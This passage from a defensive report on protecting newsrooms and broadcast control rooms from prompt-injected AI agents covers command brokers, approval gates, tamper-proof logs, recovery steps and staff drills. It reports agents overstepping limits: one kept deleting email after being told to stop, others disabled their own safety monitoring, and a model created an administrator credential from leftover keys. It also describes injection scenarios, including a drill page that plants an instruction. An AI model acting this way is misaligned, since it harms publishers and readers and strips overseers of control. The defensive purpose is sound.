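An agent that checks running orders for mistakes needs to read them, but the connection it reads through may also carry commands. Firewalls can limit which side opens a connection, but once it is open, data normally flows both ways. In MOS 4.0's "passive mode", a machine behind the firewall opens a connection, and an outside machine then uses it to send messages in. A station could therefore block every incoming connection and still receive commands from outside.

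A data diode is a link that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. In a typical design, an optical fibre has only a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other. A diode pointing out of the production zone could carry copies of running orders to the office, where agents could read them. A misled agent couldn't send anything back through that link.

A diode can't carry ordinary MOS traffic, because the sender waits for an acknowledgement before it sends the next message. Sending only the changes is also unreliable, because each change depends on the ones before it. One lost message would leave the copy of the running order wrong from then on, and the sender couldn't detect the error. A program on the production side can avoid both problems by sending the complete running order every few seconds.

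A data diode that only lets data into the playout network protects less than one that only lets data out. It can deliver clips without giving an attacker any reply, but it also lets through false or damaged clips. Small stations may find a diode too expensive just for copying a running order. They could instead have a production computer regularly send a read-only copy to the office, but this is weaker because an attacker might exploit a flaw in that computer's software.

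### A broker that accepts only listed commands

Agents that may suggest changes send them through the command broker, an ordinary program with no AI model in it. The broker accepts only a short list of commands, each with fixed fields. The agent never receives the broker's login for the newsroom system.

Suppose the council raises its count of flood deaths from 12 to 14, and the web-facing agent files a report in the staging area. A checking agent in the office notices that tonight's script has the old number. It sends the broker this request:

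```
command: replace_number
running_order: six_oclock_3_december
story: flood
version_read: 31
old_number: 12
new_number: 14
evidence: staged_report_208
```

The broker handles the request in five steps.

1. It identifies the agent by its key and checks that this agent may use `replace_number`.
2. It checks the fields. Both numbers must be whole numbers, the staged report must exist, and "12" must appear exactly once in the script.
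3. It compares the version the agent read with the current one. If somebody has edited the story since, it refuses the request and tells the agent to read the story again.
4. It asks the newsroom system whether the running order is connected to other machines and when the programme starts. It doesn't accept the agent's word for either.
5. It accepts, queues or refuses the change, and records the decision.

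The same correction can have three different results, depending on when it arrives:

| Time | State of the six o'clock running order | Broker's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | A plan, not yet connected to any machine | Accept the change and mark it for the producer, who must clear the mark before connecting the running order |
| 17:10 | Connected to the prompter, graphics and playout | Queue the change until the producer releases it |
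| 17:54 | Less than ten minutes before air | Refuse the change and show the producer a warning with a link to the evidence |

The ten-minute limit is an example, and a station should choose a limit that gives its producer time to think. The broker rejects a command to play the flood clip at any hour, because that command isn't on its list. It also rejects all changes if it can't reach the newsroom system to check the time.

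A false death toll from the lookalike site would pass these checks too. The broker limits the attack to one number in one script, but the producer has to catch the error.

The protection depends on keeping the list of allowed commands narrow. Someone will eventually ask for a `replace_text` command, because correcting names and captions one fixed field at a time is tedious. That command would let a misled agent write anything for the presenter to read. If the station adds it, the broker should always queue it. The broker must also be the agent's only route to production, because an orchestrator that reroutes around failures may otherwise bypass it.

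### Falling back to manual control

The programme has to continue even if staff cut off the broker or no longer trust the running order. The control room should have a simple way to disconnect the broker, and the operator should be able to play clips by hand from copies already on the playout server. The presenter needs a printed script, since a false change may have reached the prompter.

MOS 2.8.5 allows an operator to change the order on a playout machine by hand. The machine then reports itself as "disconnected" from the newsroom system's list. To reconnect, it requests the full running order, which replaces the operator's version. If an agent has put a false item in the newsroom system and the operator has removed it only from the playout machine, reconnecting will bring it back. Staff should therefore correct the newsroom system before reconnecting.

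Stations also need to practise working by hand. A station could produce one low-risk bulletin a month this way and check the passwords and connections of its backup equipment at the same time. Neither of the hijacked radio stations seems to have made those checks in time.

### Whether agents should control equipment directly

The case for skipping the broker rests on speed and workload. Broadcasters have to supply more outlets with live material while cutting costs. IBC (2025) says the control-room project increased efficiency and reduced the mental load on operators, but gives no measurements. *When Machines Enter the Control Room* (Kehn, 2026) reports more specific examples from a discussion between suppliers. Dan Griffin of Netgear said that adjusting microphones for a panel of speakers is hard work for a person, and that software can react at once. Steve Cooperman of Vizrt described sports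 graphics that follow players faster than an operator could.

These are good uses of automation, but neither requires reading the web. Software that balances microphones needs only the sound from them, and a station can keep its adjustments within a narrow range. Kyle Phillips of AI-Media called this approach "bounded autonomy". The panellists sell production technology, yet they too wanted people to be able to override it. Such software can reasonably run in the production zone without a broker, as long as it accepts no commands from an agent that reads outside material.

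Direct control is much harder to justify for an agent that chooses stories, scripts or captions. The producer in the example had fifty minutes to release the new death toll, so removing the producer's release step would have gained nothing useful. The IBC team also listed latency among its unsolved problems, which weakens the argument that direct control saves time. Voice control adds another risk, because a microphone in the control room may pick up the programme's sound, and an agent could mistake a guest's words for the director's.

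The workload argument is strongest at a small station where one person runs several channels overnight and may be too busy to notice if one fails. But a detector for silence or a black screen can raise the alarm or start a backup without a language model. The Virginia station's detector worked this way, but the station had mistakenly left the backup open to strangers.

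## Human approval, logs and recovery after a wrong change

Most of the designs so far leave the last decision to a person. An editor reads the staged flood report, and a producer releases the queued change to the six o'clock script. A person may notice that a figure is wrong or that a council's website is a fake, which a permission check can't do. But people approve bad changes too, especially when requests arrive all day, so a newsroom needs a way to find out what happened and undo as much of it as possible.

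### What makes an approval gate work

The publishing system has to enforce an approval gate, because an agent may ignore an instruction to ask first. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The email system did not require confirmation, so the agent was able to start deleting messages from the researcher's inbox without it, and it carried on when told to stop.

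An agent that writes its own confirmation box can also misdescribe the change. A misled agent could ask "Fix a small error in the flood story?" and then change the death toll from 12 to 40.

Suppose instead that the council really has raised its count from 12 to 14, and a drafting agent proposes a correction to the live article. A proper gate would work like this:

1. The agent saves its proposal in the staging area. Its account has no right to publish.
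2. The CMS compares the proposal with the live article and shows the editor every difference, including any in the headline, captions and search summary. Beside them it shows the council's page as the agent's browser recorded it.
3. The editor approves the change from their own account, in a browser where no agent runs.
4. The CMS stores the approval with a fingerprint of the text, which is a short code that changes if a single character changes. It also stores the version of the article that the new text replaces and the places where it may appear.
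5. The publishing service computes the fingerprint again just before publishing. If the text has changed, or somebody has edited the live article in the meantime, the service refuses and the editor gets a new request.

The last step stops an agent from getting approval for one text and publishing another. Approval for the website shouldn't cover a push alert. Approval should also expire, perhaps after an hour, because a death toll that was right at lunchtime may be wrong by evening.

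Editors also need to be able to alter a proposed change, not just approve or refuse it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon service for building agents that has one mode for simple approval and another that lets the person alter the details first. A refusal should also prevent the agent from making the same change another way. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner describes refusing several requests from an agent, which then continued using another approach.

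### What the approver needs to see

A person approving an agent's next action can miss a problem even when the action is described exactly. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to check some invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Planted text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and the tool, the recipient and the file name all look right. In a newsroom, an agent might ask to send a partner outlet a background file that it had compiled partly from a reporter's notes on a confidential source.

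Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of approval request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
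| The exact action, the user's original limits and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the last version, a sentence above the buttons explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of rearranging them is less certain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, but the data are also compatible with no effect. Even with the best version, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and editors on a deadline might do better or worse.

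The summary shown to the approver also has to come from the system's own record of what the agent did. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files went into which others. It detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations, and the approver would have had no warning of the rest. A clearer display may also make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a new display helped people find agents' errors faster and raised their confidence, but didn't make them more accurate.

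Many current approval requests don't show what effect an action will have. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, people let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A CMS request that reads "update post 4471" also doesn't show what will change in the post.

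### How people handle repeated requests

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high rate isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An editor supervising an agent under SPIDES, which needed 1.84 approvals per completed task, would reach 50 requests after 28 tasks.

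Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than an editor whose name is on the story. Part of the fall over time may also not be real, if the testers who got through 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest. But real editors would still miss more than half of the dangerous requests even if they caught three times as many as the testers did.

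Other groups have also found that people are poor at noticing when an agent misleads them. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues had 303 people do tasks such as choosing a job candidate with the help of an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6 per cent noticed the deception, and in some scenarios experts did worse than others. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 12 people's everyday AI use and ran an experiment on 36 people programming with an agent. It reports that people's supervision often lapses without their realising. Asking editors is therefore a poor way to find out whether they still read each request carefully.

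Supervision has some value. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web pages in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But the supervisors focused on the agent's path and paid less attention to the rest of the page.

Evidence is mixed on whether sending people fewer approval requests helps. Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 approved or refused every action. Another group of 35 first set a rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or publishing information. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but the rate at which this group blocked unwanted actions was 20.1 percentage points lower.

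This was mostly because of how people used the rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, then approved 66.8 per cent of the unwanted actions when the requests came, compared with 40.3 per cent in the group that decided everything. For a public post revealing that the user was travelling, the approval rates were 48.4 and 20.6 per cent. Yan compared whole designs, and some people joined the rules group later without random assignment, so the study doesn't show that fewer requests made anyone less careful. It does suggest that a newsroom shouldn't leave individuals to decide which actions are set to "never". If no agent should send alerts unaided, agents' accounts should lack permission to send them, and nobody should be asked to approve one.

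Automated checks can also reduce the number of requests for human approval. Anthropic's check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in its experiment, and the testers caught six of the 116 it missed. Such a check could handle routine steps in a newsroom, such as opening pages. But a false death toll looks like an ordinary edit, so a check could miss it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

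Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes but only 3 per cent of its requests to approve individual actions. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but people seem to engage more with a whole proposal than with one step of it. A newsroom would do better to ask an editor to approve a finished correction than every click that led to it.

### The pressure on editors

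Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, published in August 2026, draws on interviews with 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics from 13 countries. Almost every newsroom still saw human oversight as its main protection against AI errors, but several people described the strain it puts on staff. Sannuta Raghu, head of AI product at the Indian news site Scroll, said staff now go through text "with this fine-tooth comb" when they would otherwise have been comfortable publishing it. In response, Scroll has limited how much AI-assisted work it expects staff to review. Annika Ruoranen, formerly in charge of responsible AI at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, worried that the extra work falls to middle managers whose days are already full.

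The experiments give reason to take the complaints seriously, though interviews can't measure how many errors tired editors miss. Scroll's limit seems better than telling people to concentrate harder.

European law may encourage superficial checks. Since 2 August 2026, publishers in the EU have had to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless it has had human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. A publisher that wants to avoid the label has a reason to count a quick click of approval as a review. Veronika Macurova Krizova of Czech Television, who helped draw up the EU's code of practice on the subject, is sceptical about how the exception will work and pointed out that it is easy not to open the cited sources.

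A Norwegian newsroom uses AI on more than 200 stories a day and has a person check every one, according to Trattner (2026) in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*. Trattner argues that the check takes little effort for whoever did the work. A reporter who has just phoned the council knows the death toll, while a duty editor has to look it up. If each check took five minutes, 200 stories would need nearly 17 hours, which a staff of reporters could share but one editor could not manage alone. Stories that an agent finds by itself are harder to check because no reporter has already done the work.

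### Matching approval to what staff can undo

With limited attention to spend, a newsroom should spend it on the changes that are hardest to reverse. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with five agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, takes a similar line. According to TechInformed, it calls for human approval of actions that have a high impact or are difficult to reverse. For a newsroom, the tiers might look like this:

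| Change | What staff can undo | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| New draft | Everything | Nobody |
| Repaired links on live pages | Nearly everything | One editor, for the whole batch |
| New article | The page, but not copies or screenshots | One editor |
| Correction to a live article | The page, but not what earlier readers believe | One editor, plus a second for death tolls, accusations and quotations |
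| Push alert | Almost nothing once phones have shown it | Two people |
| Live broadcast | Nothing that has aired | The producer, with no agent requests in the last minutes before air |
| Permanent deletion from the archive | Nothing without a separate backup | Two people |

Requiring a second approver for ordinary articles creates too much work to prevent mistakes that staff can usually fix in seconds. If each person independently approved 24.2 per cent of unsafe requests, as in Hossain and colleagues' best version, two would let through only 5.9 per cent. But both would approve 73.6 per cent of harmless requests, so they would send back more than a quarter of good changes.

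Two editors who read the same summary may miss the same error, and the second may check less carefully after seeing that the first has approved. The second editor should therefore do a different check, such as finding the council's site independently or phoning the council, before learning what the first decided.

A second approver is worth a delay of a few minutes for a push alert about the death toll, because the public loses little by waiting and staff can't take the alert back. But for an evacuation order, a newsroom could reasonably accept one approver if the wording comes from a fixed template and the order comes from an address on its official list. Deleting footage is never urgent, so waiting for a second approver does almost no harm.

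### What the log has to record

When somebody finds a wrong figure in the flood story, the log should let an investigator follow it from the web page to the audience. That requires:

- the person or schedule that started the task, and the exact request
- the agent's account, the model version and the tools it could use
- every page the agent opened, with a saved copy, since a hostile page's owner can replace it within minutes
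- each command the agent sent, in full, and the system's answer, including refusals
- the text before and after the change
- who approved it, when, what the screen showed them and the fingerprint of the approved text
- every feed, app, partner and alert service that received the new version

Every log entry for a task should include the same task number. The browser, the CMS and the alert system usually keep separate logs, and if their clocks differ by two minutes, an investigator may conclude that the approval came after the change.

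The agent's own summary of its work can't replace the log, and the agent mustn't be able to edit the log or switch it off. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

The CMS and the network proxy should therefore write the log entries and send them straight to a separate server, using accounts that can add entries but can't change or delete them. Each entry can include a fingerprint of the one before, so removing or altering an entry breaks the chain. Someone with full control of the log server could still rebuild the chain, so the newsroom should regularly store the latest fingerprint somewhere else. TechInformed reports that the agencies' guidance also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a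 person has approved it.

Records outside an agent's control proved valuable after OpenAI's agents wrote to a German wiki. Researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there and rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

A log this complete is sensitive because it contains unpublished stories and perhaps the names of sources. Only a few people should be able to read it, and the newsroom should delete the saved text after a fixed period.

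### Carrying approvals between newsroom tools

An approval usually stays in the system where the editor gave it. When a flood story moves from the CMS to the newsroom computer system and then to graphics, the operator who types the caption may not know that the death toll is still unconfirmed. The open-source Story Object Model is one attempt to fix this. Priestley (2026), in *'Everything talks, but nothing understands'*, describes it as a way for newsroom tools to share what is known about a story, what is uncertain, where the information came from, and what editors have approved or decided.

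For the flood story, such a record might show a death toll of 14, the council's page as the source, and one editor's approval at 14:20. The caption operator could check the number without phoning the web desk, and an investigator could see where it was sent.

The record should inform people but not authorise any action by itself. An agent with a tool that can edit the record may be able to write "approved" in it, so the publishing service still needs to check the approval where the editor gave it. The benefit also depends on suppliers, because a graphics system that ignores the record leaves a gap in it. A playout machine may similarly ignore the "approved" mark in a MOS running order.

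Raghu's News Atom, another proposal, attaches source information to individual sentences. A sentence giving a death toll, for example, could then keep its source when a reporter copies it into another story. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for news, is exploring with Raghu whether the News Atom or a newer version could become a standard.

### Recovering from a wrong change

Suppose human approval fails and, at 14:02, a misled agent changes the death toll in a live flood story from 12 to 40. A reader complains at 14:20. If editors correct the figure before removing the agent's access, the agent can put the false figure back, much as the Polish Press Agency's attackers sent a second dispatch.

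1. **Stop the agent.** The duty editor disables the agent's account, which should take seconds, and an engineer stops the running program and any schedule that would restart it. If two people are available, one can correct the figure while the other does this. Nobody should wipe the agent's machine, which may hold evidence.

2. **Revoke its tokens.** Disabling an account doesn't always end sessions that are already open, and some services accept a token until it expires without checking the account again. The engineer should cancel access tokens, refresh tokens, application passwords and browser sessions, then try one to confirm that it fails. The search has to include credentials the agent could have read or created. In a test at OpenAI, a model used key material left behind by earlier agent activity to make itself a new administrator credential, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs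 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

3. **Restore the earlier version.** The editor first uses the log to list everything the agent changed after it opened the hostile page, since the reader may have noticed only one error. Restoring the whole article as it stood at 14:01 would erase a road closure that a reporter added at 14:10, so the editor should compare the versions and put back only the affected text. It is also worth checking that saving the article won't send a new alert.

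4. **Clear caches and syndicated copies.** Many sites use a content delivery network, a set of servers that keep copies of pages close to readers. An engineer tells it to discard the old page, then opens the story from outside the office to check. Partner feeds need an update with the same identifier as the false version, so that partners' software replaces the story instead of adding another. Staff should phone partners who may have used the figure by hand, and look for it in scheduled newsletters, social media posts, graphics and the six o'clock script.

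5. **Publish a correction.** It should give the wrong figure, the right one and the times between which the error was live, which the log can supply. Every channel that carried the false figure needs its own correction. The newsroom shouldn't wait for the last partner to respond, or announce that it was hacked before it knows.

On a live channel, the operator cuts away from the false item before doing any of this.

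Some effects remain after all five steps. A reader who saw "40 dead" at 14:05 and closed the page may never see the correction. The newsroom can't delete recordings of the bulletin or emails already in inboxes, and it can only ask partners to remove their copies.

Leaks are worse than false statements because a correction doesn't help. If the agent pasted a confidential source's name into a story, an editor can remove it in seconds, but anyone who read it still knows the name. Somebody should contact the source at once, while colleagues are still shutting the agent down.

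## Staff rules and training

Someone has to notice and report a wrong change before anyone can undo it. Staff can remove a technical separation during ordinary work without seeing an error message, so the person who made the wrong change possible may also be the one best placed to report it.

### How staff undo a separation by accident

Suppose a reporter installs an AI browser on the computer where they edit. During setup, the browser offers to import passwords from the old one, and the reporter accepts, as most people do. The agent can now log in to the CMS. It can also get into the CMS if someone leaves a CMS login open in the research browser.

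Staff can easily expose a credential by pasting it into a chat with an agent. For example, a web editor whose automation has stopped working may paste in the automation's CMS key and ask what is wrong. Even if the agent finds the fault, the key stays in the conversation. If the agent later opens a hostile page in that conversation, text planted on the page could make it use the key or send it to an attacker.

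An audience editor who only wants a weekly list of the most-read stories might connect an assistant to the CMS and click "allow" on a page that gives it permission to read and write. People who make such connections often don't know everything the account can do. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an Australian whose AI assistant booked gym classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had approved neither change, and the assistant couldn't put the customer back.

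Some staff have an agent without installing anything. Martin Shelton of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, a non-profit that trains journalists in digital security, points out that suppliers build AI into software people already use, such as Gemini in Google's products. His team gets many questions from journalists about what to allow, including one from an organisation worried about staff using AI without their employer's knowledge.

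Such questions show that newsrooms are worried, but not how common unapproved use is. *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds* (Mayhew, 2026) gives some indirect evidence from a survey of 448 people in newsrooms across 86 countries. The survey found that 61 per cent of newsrooms offered no formal training in new skills, and 45 per cent of respondents said unclear uses or strategy were holding AI back. Staff without training or clear direction seem likely to choose their own tools. But 52 per cent of respondents also reported cultural resistance or scepticism, and sceptical staff may not install any tools. The survey was about obstacles to adoption, and the consultancy FT Strategies, which helped run it, also sponsored the article.

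A newsroom can get better figures for itself by counting the extensions in staff browsers and the outside programs connected to work accounts.

### What a written rule should contain

A useful rule can fit on one page:

| Part of the rule | Example wording |
|---|---|
| Inventory | The systems editor keeps a list of every AI tool in use, including features inside other software, with its owner and the accounts it can reach. |
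| Permitted and barred systems | Agents may read public sites from the research browser. No agent may run in a browser where a member of staff is logged in to the CMS, the newsroom computer system or broadcast equipment. |
| Data classes | Staff may give an agent only the material that its data class allows. |
| Exceptions | The duty editor and the systems editor must both agree in writing. Each exception covers one task and has an end date. |
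| Mistakes | Phone the duty desk at once, even if nothing seems to have changed. Nobody faces discipline for an honest mistake they report promptly. |

Shelton recommends starting with the inventory, because a newsroom can't set rules for tools it doesn't know about. In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies go further, recommending that organisations keep a trusted registry of agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent not on it. This works for an agent with its own key, but an extension that uses a reporter's login has no separate key to block. The guidance doesn't cover staff who install their own tools. A newsroom could start with a month's amnesty, which would probably uncover more of these tools than a threat would.

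The Freedom of the Press Foundation advises journalists not to use agents on any device or network that handles highly sensitive information, and not to connect agents to any account whose abuse could seriously harm their reputation. For a news organisation, the CMS is such an account. The advice about networks is harder to apply in an office, where an investigations team may share a connection with the sports desk, and the foundation doesn't explain how to divide a network.

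The agencies recommend limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. They leave each organisation to decide which tasks are low-risk, based on an action's likely impact and whether staff can reverse it.

A newsroom can borrow its data classes from EBU recommendation R 168, which classifies information as Public, Restricted, Confidential or Strictly Confidential according to the damage its exposure would cause. Restricted material should stay on infrastructure the company controls. For Strictly Confidential material, the EBU proposes encryption with keys that service providers don't know. This effectively rules out ordinary cloud AI services, which have to read text to process it. Shelton similarly suggests that a newsroom could bar online transcription of confidential interviews but allow transcription on a journalist's own computer.

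These classes are about secrecy, so they are a poor guide to what an agent may change. A published flood story belongs in the lowest class because everyone can already read it, yet a false edit to it could do far more harm than a leaked shift plan. A newsroom therefore needs a separate rule for changes, as in this example:

| Material | EBU class | Which agent may read it | What an agent may change |
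|---|---|---|---|
| Live flood story | Public | Any approved agent | Nothing, but it may save a proposed correction |
| Next week's shift plan | Restricted | One on company-controlled machines | A draft of the plan |
| Tonight's running order | Confidential | An approved internal agent with no web access | Only what the command broker accepts |
| A source's name and recordings | Strictly Confidential | None, except a transcription model on an isolated newsroom computer | Nothing |

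Neither the foundation nor the EBU's summary of R 168 specifies who should grant exceptions. The agencies want policies to define who is legally accountable and who owns the risk, but each organisation has to name those people itself. Requiring two people to approve an exception makes sense because the duty editor knows how urgent the story is and the systems editor knows what the access would allow.

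The three sources also give staff little help with reporting a mistake. The agencies recommend testing procedures for detecting and containing a compromised agent, but a reporter who has pasted a password into a chatbot needs a phone number to call. The reporter should tell whoever answers which tool they used, which account it could reach and when it happened. They should leave the conversation open, because it may be the only record of what the agent read. An administrator can then cancel the password without waiting to find out whether the agent misused it.

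Shelton adds that the rule should tell staff what technical support, training and money they can expect. If the rule requires a research browser and nobody has time to set one up, reporters will use the browser they already have.

### Training by role

*AI literacy*, a guide from Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, suggests teaching AI in stages, from the basics to training for particular roles. The newsroom survey supports role-specific training, since it attributed weak technical skills partly to generic training that ignores journalists' needs. Reporters and engineers can make different mistakes, so each group needs its own exercise.

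Journalists can't be expected to spot text planted to manipulate an agent, so they mainly need to learn where to run one. In the training exercise, each journalist receives a link from a supposed reader and has to summarize the page with an agent's help. A trainer watches which browser they choose and whether it is logged in to the CMS. Anyone who uses the research browser passes, even if the summary is poor.

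Editors who approve changes need practice checking them against the evidence. A trainer gives them twenty proposed corrections, three of them bad. One cites a lookalike council site, another changes a caption without mentioning it in the summary, and the third relies on yesterday's death toll. The trainer counts the good corrections each editor refuses as well as the bad ones they approve, because an editor could catch all three bad ones by refusing everything.

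Broadcast engineers should practise on equipment disconnected from the transmitter. Ten minutes before a rehearsal bulletin, a trainer puts a false item in the running order. The engineers have to disconnect the command broker, play the programme by hand and then reconnect the playout machine without bringing the false item back.

In the exercise for administrators, a colleague sets up a test agent with an account, two tokens, an open browser session and an application password created under a reporter's name. The administrators then have a limited time to find and cut off all the agent's access and prove that each credential no longer works. They will probably find the account first and the application password last, if they find it at all.

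### A drill from the test page to the review

A drill can test the route from a reader's tip to the CMS without changing anything in the CMS.

1. The managing editor and the systems editor choose a quiet morning and check that the AI suppliers' terms allow the test. They tell staff that a drill will happen within three months and that results won't affect anyone's job.
2. A developer publishes an invented account of a flooded street on a test site, at an address nobody could guess. It includes a sentence asking AI agents to put the word "heron" in their summary and open a certain page on the CMS's domain. That page is blank and can't change anything.
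3. The developer visits the blank page by hand to confirm that the CMS records the visit. The developer then tries the test page with each approved agent, in a browser that has no CMS login.
4. At ten o'clock the organisers send the link to six reporters through the ordinary tip form. Each reporter gets a slightly different address, so the organisers can tell the visits apart.
5. The organisers watch the logs for an hour. If anyone starts writing a story from the invented account, they stop the drill immediately.
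6. At eleven they tell the six reporters, delete both pages and collect the agents' summaries.

The organisers then compare the summaries, the test site's log and the CMS's record of logged-in sessions.

| What they find | What it means |
|---|---|
| "Heron" in a summary | The agent followed text on the page |
| A visit to the blank page by an agent | The agent also had a network route to the CMS |
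| A visit that used a reporter's CMS session | A real attack could have used that reporter's rights |
| No visit, but an open CMS session in the agent's browser | The model ignored the text, but the separation had failed |

The bottom row matters most because current models ignore most planted instructions. Suppose none of the six agents adds "heron" to its summary, but two reporters opened the tip in the browser where they edit. An organiser who checked only the summaries would record six passes and miss that those two reporters had no protection except the model's judgement.

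The review takes half an hour that afternoon, and the notes leave out names. The organisers ask the two reporters why they used the editing browser. Both say they clicked the link in their email, and the computer opened it in the default browser. Since neither reporter chose the wrong browser, the systems editor changes the setting so that links from the tip form open in the research browser, which does more good than another lecture about browsers would. The organisers record the change in the inventory and repeat the drill a month later with a different page.

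If an agent reaches the CMS through a reporter's session, the systems editor should close that route the same day and search the logs for earlier visits.

### Whether training works

The best evidence on security training comes from phishing, the use of emails that trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed an eight-month trial at UC San Diego Health, which sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees in 2023, using ten different messages.

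The study randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Those in the control group saw an error page if they clicked a link. The other four groups saw training pages, which were either static or interactive and gave either general advice or advice about the email that had fooled them.

Training helped only slightly. Across the ten messages, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average than the control group. After adjusting for differences between messages and other factors, Ho and colleagues found that training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5 per cent. The message itself mattered much more. A fake password reset fooled 1.8 per cent of recipients, while a fake change to the holiday policy fooled 30.8 per cent. By the end, 56 per cent of employees had clicked at least once.

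In a newsroom of 200 people, a reduction of 1.7 points would mean three or four fewer clicks per email, but an attacker may need only one click. If the 200 people decided independently, even the password-reset email that fooled 1.8 per cent would have about a 97 per cent chance of fooling at least one of them.

More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. In the interactive groups, employees who finished a session had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking afterwards than those who did not. The sessions may have taught them something, or careful people may be more likely to finish. The hospital's compulsory annual security course showed no benefit. Employees who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before.

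*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reported an earlier trial with more discouraging results. Offering employees voluntary training after they clicked on a phishing email didn't help. Among those offered it, 801 clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 among those who weren't. The trial didn't test compulsory training.

Neither trial involved AI agents, and phishing differs from prompt injection. A phishing email is meant to trick a person, so training tries to improve a judgement that people must make again with every message. With prompt injection, the reporter may only open a tip, which is part of the job, and the agent makes the mistake. Teaching reporters to use a separate browser may therefore work better than teaching them to recognise hostile messages, because it is one simple habit that a computer setting can support, but the phishing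 results can't confirm this. Ho and colleagues also studied only one health organisation and didn't measure whether training made people report suspicious emails faster, which may be its most useful effect in a newsroom.

Research on deceptive agents gives some support for practising with simulated attacks. Li and colleagues' study of compromised agents also compared three warnings. The detection rate was 8.6 per cent among people who saw only a notice at the start, 20 per cent with a reminder beside every answer, and 25 per cent with an alert that interrupted suspicious output. Alerts helped most when the answer was easy to check. Detection rose from 9.8 to 50 per cent in a web search task, but only from 9.3 to 15 per cent in an email task.

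After the experiment, more than 90 per cent of those who had noticed an attack under the two stronger warnings said they would be more cautious. Li and colleagues therefore propose a "security flight simulator", where people can make mistakes safely. But the researchers recorded only what people intended to do, and did not test them later or compare them with an untrained group. The paper also gives inconsistent group sizes, with about 100 people per warning in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. Relying on warnings also carries a risk, because people who missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards, and some took the alerts as a sign that the system was looking after them.

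*TrainShield* (2026) combines training with a technical control. Its browser extension blocks a risky action and then gives the user a short quiz. Participants liked the idea and said it made them more aware of risks, though some couldn't see how the quiz related to the blocked action. These ratings don't show that anyone behaved more safely, but the block can prevent harm even if the user learns nothing from the quiz.

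Dawkins and Haney, in *Beyond the Click*, present three experts' views on why many phishing programmes fail to change behaviour and stress the need for meaningful measures. A newsroom will struggle to measure how well its own training works. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed 2,095 people per group to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points, and few newsrooms have that many staff. Comparing this year's drill with last year's can also mislead, because one test page may be much more tempting than another. A drill is mainly useful for finding open routes, such as tip links that open in the wrong browser, and six reporters can be enough for that.

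### Whether a rule that people can ignore is worth writing

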